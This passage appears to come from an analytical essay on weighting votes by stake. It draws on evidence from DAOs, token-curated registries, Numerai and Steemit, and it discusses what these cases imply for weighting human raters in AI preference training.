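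Delegates who look independent may also have ties to the same investor. Bongaerts and colleagues studied delegates affiliated with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invested early in Uniswap. They looked at the 84 accounts that had ranked among the top five voters at least once, excluding a16z's own. After controlling for other factors, they estimated that affiliates received roughly 2,700 to 3,500 times as many delegated votes as the other accounts. The multiple is so large partly because most accounts had no delegated votes on a typical day. In the 11 final-stage votes in which a16z took part, an affiliate voted against it only once.

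The researchers suspect that a16z used its affiliates to make Uniswap look more decentralized than it was. The voting record is weak evidence for this, because top voters with no ties to a16z agreed with one another about as often. Still, such ties would distort any measure that treats each account as a separate voter. Ten delegates with 10% of the votes each count as ten effective voters, but if four of them always follow the same investor, the number falls to about 4.5.

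### Whether concentration does harm

Han, Lee and Li give a theoretical reason to expect harm from large holders, but not always from the largest. Suppose a DAO's tokens are worth $100 million, and a proposal would reduce their value by 10% while secretly benefiting one large holder. A holder with 10% of the tokens would lose only $1 million but might have to buy another 40% to win the vote, and buying that many would push up the price. A holder with 80% could win without buying anything but would lose $8 million. The danger is greatest in between, where a holder with 45% would need few extra tokens and would lose $4.5 million.

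To test this, the researchers compared each DAO's voting concentration in one week with its growth in the next, measured by the value of users' deposits. They compared each DAO with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between DAOs. They report that weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower when the previous week's voting concentration, measured by the HHI, was one standard deviation (0.27) higher.

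That figure leaves out the curve in their estimates, which makes the effect weaker as concentration rises. With the curve included, an increase in the HHI from the average of 0.32 to 0.59 predicts about 1.2 points less growth per week. This is small compared with the standard deviation of weekly growth, which was 20 points, but over a year it would add up to a loss of nearly half the deposits. Above an HHI of 0.67, further concentration predicts faster growth, as the theory suggests it might.

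Whether concentration causes slow growth is less certain. If people lose interest in a DAO, fewer of them vote and some withdraw their deposits, so concentration and slow growth could appear together without one causing the other. Han, Lee and Li tried to address this by studying 138 DAOs that had given away tokens to users, which made voting less concentrated. They again found a curved relationship, but giveaways also attract attention and new users, which could raise growth directly. Taken at face value, the curve in this test also turns upward at an HHI of about 0.17, so it does not show harm at typical levels of concentration. Madhwal and colleagues looked at token prices instead of deposits and found no reliable link between concentration and either average returns or total market value. Their main test of market value covered only 28 DAOs and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

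Defenders of concentrated power can point out that large holders lose the most from bad decisions and so have the most reason to study proposals carefully. Some evidence suggests that power goes to people who do the work. In Uniswap, accounts that had made a proposal received about 59 times as many delegated votes as those that had not. Bongaerts and colleagues also cite research on three DAOs, including Uniswap, finding that powerful delegates usually voted the same way as the wider community.

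But the people who vote often aren't the ones who would lose money. Across the Uniswap accounts in the study, again excluding a16z's own, votes from the delegates' own tokens averaged 0.04 million, compared with 128 million from other people's tokens. Intermediaries such as Convex also vote with tokens whose financial risk falls mostly on their customers. Delegates may still care about their reputations, and owners can take their votes back, but neither safeguard is the same as delegates having their own money at stake. The argument that voters have money at stake is an even weaker defense of unequal weights in preference training, where raters usually lose nothing if the model turns out badly.

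### A feedback pool with the same weights

Suppose a developer recruited 5,000 raters and weighted them as unequally as voters in the median DAO, giving an HHI of 0.252. The pool would be about as statistically precise as four equally weighted raters. If raters were evenly split between two answers and their weights were unrelated to their preferences, the typical sampling error would be 25 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for 5,000 equally weighted raters. Adding thousands more raters with very little weight would hardly reduce the 25-point error.

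The largest rater would have 41.6% of the weight. If every rater judged a pair, the answer this person chose would get the higher score unless raters with more than 86% of the remaining weight chose the other one. A large delegate in a DAO can have this much influence over every proposal, while a rater can have it only over the pairs they judge. The reward model may still extend the rater's preferences to similar prompts.

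Real rater pools can be narrow even when nobody weights them by money. In the Anthropic and WebGPT pools described earlier, a few workers supplied so much of the data that the pools had at most 31 and 18 effective raters, respectively. Both pools were broader than the median DAO, but they had far fewer effective raters than members.

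## What a weight can stand for: accuracy, strength of preference or exposure

Giving people unequal weights can be reasonable because some are more likely to be right, some care more about the outcome, and some have more to lose from a bad decision. Stake could serve as a rough measure of any of these. It works best as a measure of accuracy, and then only when people regularly lose stake when real-world outcomes show they were wrong.

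### The best weights for accuracy

Suppose a group has to choose between two answers. One of them is right, and nothing beforehand favors either. Each voter is right with a known probability p, and the voters' mistakes are independent of one another. The rule most likely to produce the right answer gives each voter the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the side with more total weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived such rules for people who share the same goal but differ in ability. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A vote for A from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

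| Voter's accuracy | Best weight | Compared with a voter at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.5 times |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 times |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 times |

Voters who are right less than half the time get a negative weight. As *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains, someone who is right 40% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 60% of the time, as long as the group counts the first person's vote in reverse.

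Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. The group is right 90% of the time if one of the best voters decides alone, 87.7% with an equal vote among all five, and 92.7% with the best weights. These weights let the two best voters decide when they agree and let the other three break the tie when they don't. The weights need not be exact, since giving the two best voters 26% or 47% of the total weight each leads to the same decisions.

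Giving one person more than half of the weight does much more damage. If a voter with 60% accuracy holds 51% of the weight, the group is right 60% of the time, however much the others know. Nine equal voters with 60% accuracy are right 73% of the time. If the other eight are 60% accurate, one voter should decide alone only if that person is right more than 96% of the time.

Token holdings vary far more than these weights do. To deserve 1,000 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, a large holder would need odds of about 10^176 to 1 of being right. Ratios that large make sense only if the small holder is barely more accurate than a coin flip.

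The formula also assumes that voters make mistakes independently. When voters tend to make the same mistakes, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing them into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc and then weighting the bloc as if it were one voter. Ten delegates who always follow the same investor would together get the weight of one delegate, no matter how many tokens they controlled.

Since the best weight depends only on accuracy, the obvious approach is to measure it directly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023). *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) proposes weighting voters by their performance in an assessment and limiting any one person's influence.

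### How token weighting affects honest votes

Voters might also correct for bad weights themselves. In *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, Tsoukalas and Falk (2020) worked out when they would. In their model, a platform estimates a product's quality by polling token holders. All holders start with the same expectation, and each then receives a private signal equal to the true quality plus a random error. Some holders get more precise signals than others. Each votes for a number, and the platform averages the votes, weighted by tokens. The tokens gain value as the estimate gets closer to the truth, so all holders want it to be accurate.

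Truthful voting can make the group's estimate worse because each voter reports their own best guess, which lies somewhere between the shared expectation and their signal. Suppose everyone expects a quality of 1, two voters each receive a signal of 4, and each signal is as reliable as the expectation. The best estimate weights all three numbers equally, which gives (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3. But each voter's best guess is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, so truthful votes average 2.5 however the two divide the tokens. This average gives the shared expectation too much weight because both votes include it. If the signals differed, unequal holdings would cause a further error by favoring one of two equally reliable signals.

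Strategic voters allow for both problems. If one holds 20% of the tokens and the other 80%, they vote 6 and 2.25, and the weighted average is exactly 3. The smaller holder exaggerates to make up for having less weight. In general, voter i multiplies the gap between signal and expectation by

αᵢ = σ² / [τᵢσᵢ² (1 + Σ σ²/σⱼ²)]

and adds the result to the expectation. Here τᵢ is the voter's share of the tokens, σᵢ² is the variance of the error in the voter's signal, and σ² is the variance of quality around the shared expectation. The sum covers all voters.

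Tsoukalas and Falk prove that the platform gets the best possible estimate if everyone votes this way. The same is true under equal weights, so token weighting adds nothing. To follow the strategy, voters also need to know how many tokens they hold and how precise everyone's signals are. If one voter is truthful, the platform can no longer reach the best estimate, and each additional truthful voter makes the estimate less accurate.

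People can make up for a low weight by exaggerating only when they vote on a scale, and Tsoukalas and Falk say their model is less suitable for yes-or-no decisions. A rater who chooses between two texts cannot exaggerate, so badly chosen weights in preference training would usually go uncorrected.

If all voters are truthful and have equally precise signals, equal weights are at least as accurate as token weights, and their advantage grows as holdings become more unequal. Token weights can be more accurate when some voters are better informed, but only if holdings roughly match knowledge. In an example with two voters, token weights were more accurate when the better-informed voter held between 50% and about 88% of the tokens. Above that range, the platform made too little use of the other voter's information. When holdings were drawn at random, the variance of the platform's error exceeded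 the minimum by about 0.15 on average under token weights and 0.10 under equal weights.

These averages treat wealth and knowledge as unrelated, which puts token weighting at a disadvantage. Token weighting wins for about 40% of all possible splits of tokens between the two voters, but for 77% of the splits in which the better-informed voter has at least half of the tokens. Whether it works in a real system therefore depends largely on whether wealthier voters know more, which can't be determined from the model.

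### When information takes work

Tsoukalas and Falk tested whether having more at stake makes voters study a question more carefully by letting them work to get more precise signals before voting. Larger holders did work harder in the model, but only because they owned more of the platform and gained more from its success. They would have worked just as hard if everyone had an equal vote, so their extra effort doesn't justify giving them more votes.

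All voters in the model also do too little research, because each does all the work of their own research but receives only part of the benefit. For 16 voters who start with equally precise signals, have almost no prior expectation and hold equal numbers of tokens, the model's formulas imply that the variance of their error is twice what a central coordinator could achieve by assigning the work. If one voter held 90% of the tokens and the others split the rest equally, the variance would be 2.7 times what the coordinator could achieve. The largest holder would do more research, but not enough to make up for everyone else doing less.

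Raters usually own no part of the model, so their pay has to provide the motive. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, study similar voters, delegates who care only about their pay and the cost of their effort. Delegates who work harder become better informed and attract more voting power. With a fixed budget and a constant cost per unit of effort, large committees whose members all work equally hard make decisions hardly better than picking whichever option seemed more likely at the start.

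For example, suppose the budget is just enough to make one delegate perfectly informed about a question with two equally likely answers. If 101 delegates share the money and the work equally, each answers correctly about 50.5% of the time, and a majority vote is correct at most 54% of the time. This is a serious argument for concentrating weight on a few people who do careful work, regardless of their wealth. The argument is weaker if a little effort greatly improves accuracy, since many low-effort judgments can then be very accurate when combined.

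Beccuti and Schneider also examine how to pay these delegates. The voting system has no access to the right answer, so pay can depend only on effort and votes. Pay proportional to effort gives delegates no financial reason to vote honestly or dishonestly. Paying only the winning side, provided it includes a majority of the delegates, can make honesty more profitable. But it also allows an outcome in which everyone votes the same way regardless of what they learned, since anyone who disagreed would lose their pay.

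### Betting as a case for wealth weighting

The best case for weighting by wealth comes from betting, because accurate bettors gradually become wealthier than inaccurate ones. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyze a market in which people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. The bettors follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of their wealth. If the price is m, someone who thinks the event has a higher probability, p, spends a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of their wealth on shares. Someone who thinks it less likely bets a fraction (m − p) / m against it. The two sides balance when

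m = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is each bettor's share of all the wealth. The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

Suppose two bettors are equally wealthy, and one puts the chance of an event at 80% while the other puts it at 40%. The price is $0.60. The first bets half of her wealth on the event, and the second bets a third of his against it. If the event happens, she ends up with 67% of their combined wealth and he has 33%. If a similar event comes up and neither has changed their mind, the price will be $0.67.

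Each bettor's share of the wealth is multiplied by pᵢ / m when an event happens and by (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − m) when it doesn't. This is exactly how Bayes' rule would update the probability that each bettor is the one with the right beliefs, starting from their initial shares of the wealth. In a simulation, 100 bettors bet on the same kind of event 150 times. Their beliefs never changed, but the price closely followed how often the event had happened so far, because wealth moved to the bettors whose beliefs were closest to that frequency.

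Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. The market's total logarithmic loss, the measure used to fit a reward model, exceeds that of any bettor by at most ln(1 / w), where w is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. If the best bettor starts with 0.1% of the wealth, the difference is at most 6.9, which is about the loss from giving ten events a 50% chance each. Because this limit applies to the total, the possible difference in average loss shrinks as the number of bets grows.

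The correction can still be slow. Suppose someone with 0.1% of the wealth correctly gives each event a 90% chance, and everyone else says 60%. That person would need about 30 bets to have as much wealth as everyone else combined, which would take a month if a new question came up every day but 30 years if one came up every year.

Ordinary token votes have no such correction. If a DAO makes a bad decision, every token loses the same percentage of its value, so the people who voted for it keep the same share of the votes. Bettors also choose how much to risk on each question, whereas token holders usually cast their whole balance however confident they are. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that when less confident bettors stake a smaller fraction of the Kelly amount, the price weights beliefs by wealth times confidence.

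### What Numerai's results show

Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on predictions from thousands of outside data scientists, applies a similar idea. Participants can lock up its token, NMR, on their own models. According to Numerai's *Staking*, the fund combines the predictions in proportion to stake, so a model with no stake has no weight. Numerai later scores the predictions against the market, paying out more tokens for good scores and destroying part of the stake for bad ones. Under rules planned for rounds starting in November 2026, a participant can gain up to 200% of the amount staked on a round or lose all of it.

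These outcomes do not depend on what participants voted for, so Numerai has the kind of feedback that DAOs lack. But each round takes 60 days to score, and participants who keep a constant total stake spread it over 64 overlapping rounds, so they can lose at most about 1.6% of it in any one round.

Numerai (2025) reported that no single model had beaten the stake-weighted average over the previous year, and the company made a similar comparison in *NumerCon 2026* (2026). This is good evidence for combining models but weak evidence for weighting them by stake, since nine equally weighted voters with 60% accuracy also do better together than any one of them does alone. A proper test would compare the stake-weighted average with an equal-weighted average of the same models and with one based on past scores, but neither announcement does this. Outsiders can't use the fund's returns to settle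 the question either, because Numerai does not disclose them, according to its *FAQ*.

Participants disagree about the weighting. In a forum discussion, *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath*, one calculated that 15 accounts controlled half of the combined model. Seven of these, with more than half of the group's stake, had negative scores for their contribution to the fund. Another participant pointed out that stake reflects people's finances as well as their confidence. A defender replied that losses would reduce the weight of bad models, and that the two largest stakers were funds whose clients would eventually withdraw their money if the models kept failing. Critics thought this would take too long, partly because participants could choose to have their contribution scores count for little or nothing in their payouts.

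The same defender noted that nobody had shown smaller stakers would have done better. He also described buying the models at the top of the rankings, staking on them and losing heavily. Weighting by recent results can fail too, because one good year may be luck. If participants can add money from outside, a wealthy one can add stake faster than they lose it in the market.

### Judgments with no independent outcome

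The market eventually shows whether a stock prediction was right. Some preference-training tasks have similar checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. But no later event can show whether a funeral speech should be solemn or funny. A system that takes stake from people who were "wrong" about such a question needs another standard, usually the majority's opinion or the developer's.

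Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose weighting raters by measured accuracy. Each rater states the probability that one response is better than another. The developer trains the model on the weighted average, releases it and learns from customers' experience which response was actually better. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

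1 − α × (average squared error)

where α controls how quickly the weights change. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. If one rater has an average squared error of 0.10 and another 0.25, the first ends up with about six times the weight of the second.

Squared error gives raters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance that a response is better can expect an error of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%. Hao and Duan prove that with their method the average gap between the pool's accuracy and the best rater's shrinks toward zero over time. With equal weights or the median response, the gap can persist. They assume that raters want to keep as much weight as possible over the long run, but someone paid to promote a product this month might accept a lower weight later.

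Their simulation used computer-generated raters and randomly chosen right answers, so it tested the update rule but not whether customers can supply a right answer. Customers will often disagree, and then "accuracy" means predicting what most of them want. In the college admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most customers don't need the Pell Grant, so a rater who recommended leaving it out would score well, while one who spoke up for low-income students would be judged inaccurate and given less weight.

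Shapley and Grofman suggest a similar definition for questions with no obvious right answer. They would count an option as correct if an infinitely large group of voters would choose it. A developer could then use the best-weights formula by measuring how often each rater agrees with the wider population. But this gives more weight to people with typical tastes. Someone who disagreed with the majority more than half the time would get a negative weight, so the system would count their vote for an option as a vote against it.

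### Money and strength of preference

Another argument for weighting by stake is that people spend more on things they care more about, so payments could in principle show the strength of feeling that votes leave out. But a dollar matters less to someone who has more of them, so a richer person may spend the same amount on something they care about less.

A common way to model this is to let a person's well-being rise with the logarithm of wealth, so that each 1% increase in wealth brings the same benefit. Suppose someone with wealth W would gain a benefit of b if their preferred answer won. The most they would pay, m, is the amount whose loss would exactly cancel that benefit:

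ln(W) − ln(W − m) = b, so m = W × (1 − e^−b)

If b is 0.001, a person with $1,000,000 would pay about $1,000 for their preferred answer, and a person with $10,000 would pay about $10. Both want their answer equally strongly, but a vote weighted by payments would count the wealthier person 100 times as much. The millionaire could outvote 99 people with $10,000 each, who would offer about $990 in total. One of those people would offer $1,000, a tenth of their wealth, only if they wanted their answer about 105 times as strongly.

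The size of the distortion depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. If well-being rose in direct proportion to wealth, both people would pay the same amount and payments would measure strength of preference accurately. If the benefit of an extra dollar fell with the square of wealth, the millionaire would pay about 10,000 times as much. Under the logarithmic assumption, a developer could correct the payments by dividing them by each person's wealth, but would need to know everyone's wealth. Quadratic voting, which makes each additional vote more expensive, reduces the advantage of spending more, but wealthier people can still afford more votes.

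Token votes are an even worse measure of strength of preference than payments. Voting doesn't use up the tokens, so a large holder with a faint preference can still cast every vote. Someone may also hold tokens as an investment and have no opinion about the proposal. The amount people own therefore usually can't show how much they care, whereas the amount they are willing to give up can when wealth is roughly equal.

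### Power in proportion to what people have at stake

People can also have a claim to more influence because a decision affects them more, whatever they know or feel about it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." By stakes they mean how much the decision affects a person's interests, understood as human flourishing rather than money, so feeling strongly about a decision does not by itself give someone a larger stake.

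On this view, equal votes are right for a general election because the outcome affects all citizens about equally. A town should decide its own local matters, and people should decide for themselves where to live or what to think, because others have little or nothing at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that giving people power in proportion to their stakes respects them more than giving them equal power, since equal votes can let a majority with little at stake impose a great loss on a minority.

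They also show how the right weights would produce good outcomes. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests. When the group chooses between x and y, each person's weight is

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

where f is a function that gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when the total of f(Iᵢ(x)) is greater than the total of f(Iᵢ(y)). For simplicity, leave out the extra importance for the badly off and suppose that 20 students would each gain 10 units from seeing information about a grant, while 80 would each lose 1 unit. An equal vote rejects the information by 80 to 20, but the weighted vote includes it by 200 to 80. The method also avoids cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it ranks every option by a single total.

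These weights can be the reverse of what people would pay. As a simplified example, let wealth stand for interests and f be the logarithm. If a proposal would give $1,000 each to a person with $10,000 and a person with $1,000,000, the poorer person gets about 95 times the weight of the richer one.

Token holdings measure one kind of exposure. If a decision reduces a token's price by 10%, someone with $1,000,000 in tokens loses 1,000 times as much money as someone with $1,000. But if the tokens are all that either of them owns, each loses a tenth of their wealth, and under the logarithmic assumption the harm is equal. If only the large holder has other wealth, the small holder is hurt more. Outsiders affected by the decision, such as customers of a lending service who hold none of its tokens, get no votes. A given balance also carries the same weight on every proposal, whereas Brighouse and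 Fleurbaey's weights depend on the two options being compared.

The people most affected by a model's answer are usually its users or others it concerns. A patient has much more at stake in medical advice than the contractor who rates it. This supports Ouyang and colleagues' suggestion of giving extra weight to raters from an affected minority. It is a weak reason to weight raters by wealth, since wealthier people often have less to lose from bad advice about debt, benefits or rent.

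Someone still has to decide who is affected and by how much, and people have a reason to exaggerate how much they are affected. Even philosophers who agree that affected people should have a say disagree about the right weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and they defend an alternative they think fits better with personal autonomy.

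Weighting by exposure can also conflict with weighting by accuracy. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he thought they would judge better, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey call unacceptable. For medical advice, a doctor may deserve more weight on whether a treatment works, while a patient may deserve more on whether its side effects are worth enduring. A single weight for each rater cannot reflect both, so a developer would have to ask the two questions separately.

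## Stake-weighted curation of lists and posts

Token-curated registries and the social network Steemit resemble preference training more than most token votes do, because their voters judge content. Registry voters decide whether a website or news outlet belongs on a list, and Steemit's voters decided which posts people saw first. Both systems paid people according to how others voted, because no later event would reveal the right answer. These payments rewarded voters for guessing what the majority would choose or for selling their votes, and the token price gave most of them little reason to do otherwise.

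### How a registry handles an application

Goldin's *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* sets out rules for a list that anyone can read for free but applicants must pay a deposit to join. The advertising technology company MetaX used a version of these rules for the adChain Registry, which opened in 2018. The registry was meant to list websites with human audiences, so that advertisers could avoid paying for fake traffic.

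Suppose a news site applies with a deposit of 100 tokens. For a set period, anyone can challenge the application by depositing another 100. If nobody does, the site joins the list. Otherwise, token holders vote, with one vote per token, and their votes stay secret until voting closes. Suppose holders of 3,000 tokens in total vote to reject the site and holders of 2,000 vote to accept it, so the site loses its deposit. If the registry gives half of a lost deposit to the winner of the challenge, the challenger gets 50 tokens and recovers their own deposit. The other 50 go to the people who voted to reject, in proportion to their tokens, so someone who voted with 600 tokens receives 10. Under Goldin's original rules, voters on the losing side keep their tokens but receive no reward. If the site had won, the challenger's deposit would have been divided the same way.

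These rules leave some doubtful sites unchallenged. A challenger gains 50 tokens by winning and loses 100 by losing, so a challenge is worthwhile only for someone more than two-thirds sure of winning. A site with a 60% chance of being voted off can therefore stay on the list without a vote.

### Why holders were expected to care about quality

Goldin's theory relies on the token's price. A good list attracts readers, readers attract applicants, and applicants have to buy tokens for their deposits, which raises the price. Holders could make a quick profit by rejecting every applicant and keeping the deposits, but nobody would apply to an empty list, and the holders' tokens would lose value. Goldin wanted to weight votes by tokens held because the largest holders gain the most from a good list and so have the most reason to vote carefully.

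The weakness is that every holder benefits from a higher price, however they voted. Suppose that rejecting a fake site would raise the price by 1%. The voter with 600 tokens would gain the equivalent of 6 tokens if the site were rejected, even after voting to accept it. If there is a 1% chance that this person's votes decide the result, their expected gain from the price for voting correctly is only 0.06 tokens, compared with about 10 tokens for being on the winning side. The price matters more to someone who owns many tokens and often decides the result, so the theory works best when a few people have most of the power.

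In *Token Curated Registries*, Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018) analyzed a later version of the rules, in which losing voters forfeit part of their tokens to the winners. They assumed that everyone knows exactly how a new listing would affect the token's value. With a challenger and more than two other voters, they found only two stable outcomes: everyone votes to accept, or everyone votes to reject. A split vote is unstable because anyone on the losing side would do better by switching. Unanimous rejection can therefore be stable even when every voter knows the site would improve the list.

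That proof assumes each voter is too small to change the result. With two voters, either of whom can block a listing, the rules favor rejection. Suppose each holds 1,000 tokens, the deposit is 100, half of it goes to the challenger, and a losing voter forfeits 10% of their tokens. If both plan to accept, either can switch, block the listing, and collect 50 tokens from the deposit and 100 from the other voter. Accepting is stable only if the new listing would raise the token's price by at least 12%.

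Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari confirm that everyone earns more when the group makes the right choice. Defenders can reply that voters might therefore settle on it, but Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari warn that nothing guarantees they will.

### What voters expect other voters to think

A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. *When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?*, a research note written for the startup Wireline, points out that the truth is rarely the only Schelling point. Voters might instead follow a widely shared prejudice, or a large holder who announces a plan to cast 1,000 votes for rejection. Secret ballots don't prevent such announcements. Entriken argues in *Token-Curated Registries, the Uses and Exploits* that if research is expensive enough, one published vote could decide the result.

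The research note also calculates when voters gain money by looking for the truth. Suppose voters match the majority 90% of the time if they do research and 50% of the time if they guess, and the winning voters share half of the lost deposit. Research then increases a voter's expected payment by 0.4 × half the deposit, divided by the number of voters who do the same research. MarTech's *MetaX launches a blockchain-based whitelist of websites* gives adChain's minimum challenge deposit as 100 tokens at 6 cents each, or $6. With that deposit, research was worth at most $1.20 to a single voter, or 12 cents each to ten voters. Few people would investigate a website's traffic for 12 cents. A larger deposit would pay for more research, but only applicants who valued a listing highly would risk it.

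Goldin foresaw part of this problem. He thought voters who chose at random would do little damage, because their votes would roughly cancel out and a few careful voters could still decide the result. He was more worried that voters might habitually choose the same side to win. If holders of 800 out of 1,000 tokens always vote to accept, the holders of the other 200 can't change the result, however well informed they are.

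The research note reports a similar result in adChain. Voters rejected Facebook and the *New York Times* as genuine publishers because, according to the note, they correctly expected most other voters to dislike both. The result was absurd if the only question was whether the sites were real. But adChain described its list as one of "high-quality" publishers with authentic audiences, and the note gives no vote counts or other evidence of the voters' motives. Some voters may have sincerely thought that Facebook was not a high-quality publisher. In that case the list measured the holders' taste, which would be just as unhelpful to an advertiser trying to avoid fake traffic.

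### What happened to real registries

Evidence about how registries performed is limited. For adChain, the main participation figure comes from MetaX, which told MarTech that the registry had "at least 100 participants" about a week after it opened. Little is known about how many people voted in a typical challenge or how many sites they rejected.

TCRParty, a 2019 experiment, is one of the better cases for defenders of stake-weighted curation. Its users voted on a list of 99 Twitter accounts about cryptocurrency, using tokens that had no monetary value. According to BREAKERMAG's *TCRParty Wants to Pay You for Finding the Smartest People on Twitter* (2019), about 400 people used it regularly in its first weeks. One used a bug to get an enormous number of tokens but mostly avoided spoiling the list with them. When the organizers tested the voters by nominating Donald Trump and Barack Obama,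 the voters quickly removed both. But the early list favored people connected with Ethereum, the blockchain that many of the first users preferred. Since the tokens were worthless, the price theory cannot explain why voters kept the list on topic. They probably did it because they enjoyed the game or wanted a good list.

Civil, a registry of news organizations, tried the same idea with real money. Token holders were to judge whether newsrooms met its ethical standards, but a council of experienced journalists could overturn their decisions. The holders could override the council only by a supermajority. Poynter (2020) reported that Civil rejected some sites for being too commercial or for being advocacy groups in disguise. These decisions sound sensible, but they are weak evidence for token voting because a council was involved.

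Civil's designers also had to limit the power of its largest holders. BREAKERMAG's *After a failed ICO, blockchain journalism startup Civil is back* reported that 66 million of the 100 million tokens went to partner organizations, the Civil company and its foundation. Donors who paid by credit card got no votes. According to Nieman Lab, Civil's main investor, ConsenSys, promised either not to vote with the tokens it was buying or to keep its votes from reflecting its outsized holding.

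The price of Civil's token gave voters little useful information about the list. *How Civil Didn't Save Journalism* (Hobbs, 2020) reports that the token fell from $0.23 in March 2019 to about $0.006 in May 2020, although more than 100 news organizations had signed up. Someone who held the token throughout that period would have lost 97% of their money, even if they had voted carefully on every newsroom. MEDLab's *Civil* attributes the collapse to a failed token sale and a slump in the cryptocurrency market.

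Ethfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, let customers vote on which tokens it should list. Its largest customers got the most votes to cast, according to its account of the first vote. When Ethfinex later redesigned the system, it admitted that voters had had neither the motivation nor the time to study each token. The exchange had a reason to criticize the old system because it was promoting the new one, but the complaint fits the theory.

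*Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism* (2018) proposes giving voters new tokens each time they vote. This would reduce the advantage of matching the majority, since both sides would receive the new tokens, but people could also collect them without doing any research. Flows.wtf, a more recent project, distributes 10% of its budgets to all token holders, according to Gitcoin's *Token Curated Registry*. That gives holders a share in the registry's success, but it also pays holders who never vote.

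### How Steemit ranked and paid for posts

Steemit, which opened in 2016, applied stake-weighted voting to far more content. Users gained voting weight by locking up a token called STEEM, and posts with more weighted votes ranked higher. Withdrawing all of the locked tokens took up to 13 weeks. A full-strength vote used about 2% of a user's voting strength, and 20% recovered each day, so a user could sustain about ten full-strength votes a day. Locked tokens also gave users votes on who ran the underlying blockchain, which made a takeover possible in 2020.

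Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked out the payment rules from Steemit's source code. In August 2018, the system created about 53,800 STEEM a day for posts, worth roughly $135,000 at the median price for that year's first eight months. Posts shared this pool in proportion to the weighted votes they received in their first seven days. The author got 75% of a post's reward, and its voters shared the other 25%. Readers did not fund the pool, and *Routed Closure* (2026) found no evidence that the company's own revenue reached it.

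Each voter's payment was

25% of the post's reward × (√(b + v) − √b) / √T × min(m / 30, 1)

where b is the weight of earlier votes, v is the weight of this vote, T is the final total, and m is the number of minutes between the post's publication and the vote. Suppose a post earns $100 and finishes with a total weight of 100. A first voter with a weight of 25 who waits half an hour receives $12.50. The last voter, with the same weight, receives $3.35. The formula therefore rewarded people for finding posts that others would vote for later, much as registries reward people for joining the majority. To discourage instant voting, it gave someone who voted after one minute only a thirtieth of the usual payment, with the rest going to the author.

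The timing of votes suggests that many voters were not reading the posts. Li and Palanisamy found that voting weight peaked six seconds after publication and again just after the 30-minute penalty ended, with larger holders contributing more to both peaks. Six seconds is too short to judge an article, although some of these voters may have been supporting authors they already trusted.

*Can social news websites pay for content and curation?* (2017) examined the first posts of 925,092 new members. Follow-up posts tended to do better when they were more personal, which suggests that users rewarded social contact more than useful information.

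### Whether the best-liked post reached the top

Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2019), in *A Puff of Steem*, tested Steemit's voting rules mathematically. In their model, each user's liking for each post is a number between 0 and 1, and the best post has the highest total across all users. Honest users look at the top of the list and vote for the posts they like, giving stronger votes to those they like more.

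One theorem shows that if any two users have different holdings, the best-liked post can fail to reach the top even when everyone is honest. For example, one user has 3 tokens and another has 1. The larger holder likes post A by 1 and post B by 0.3, while the smaller holder likes A by 0 and B by 1. B is better liked in total, by 1.3 to 1, but A wins the weighted vote by 3 to 1.9. The theorem does not show how often this happens. It also assumes that everyone's opinion should count equally, which supporters of stake weighting would dispute.

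Under Steemit's actual settings, even honest users with equal holdings would be sure to produce the right order only for up to 70 posts. With more posts, they would have to cast some votes before their voting strength had recovered, and could even put the wrong post at the top.

Kiayias and colleagues then simulated groups of users who voted only for one post, which nobody liked and which started at the bottom of the list. There were 100 honest users and 100 other posts, and everyone had the same stake. The post overtook all the others once there were about half as many group members as honest users. How much the honest users liked each post was random and averaged 0.5, so a typical post received about half of their possible support, and a group half their size could match that by always voting at full strength. With unequal stakes, a single user with enough stake could do the same.

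### Bought votes and self-votes

Authors had a strong financial reason to vote for themselves. Suppose a holder cast 1% of all the voting weight on a day in August 2018, directing about 538 STEEM of rewards. If she voted for other people's posts, she could expect at most about 135 STEEM, because voters shared only a quarter of each reward. If she voted for her own posts and nobody else did, she would keep all 538. She could also sell her votes to another author, who would profit at any price below 403 STEEM.

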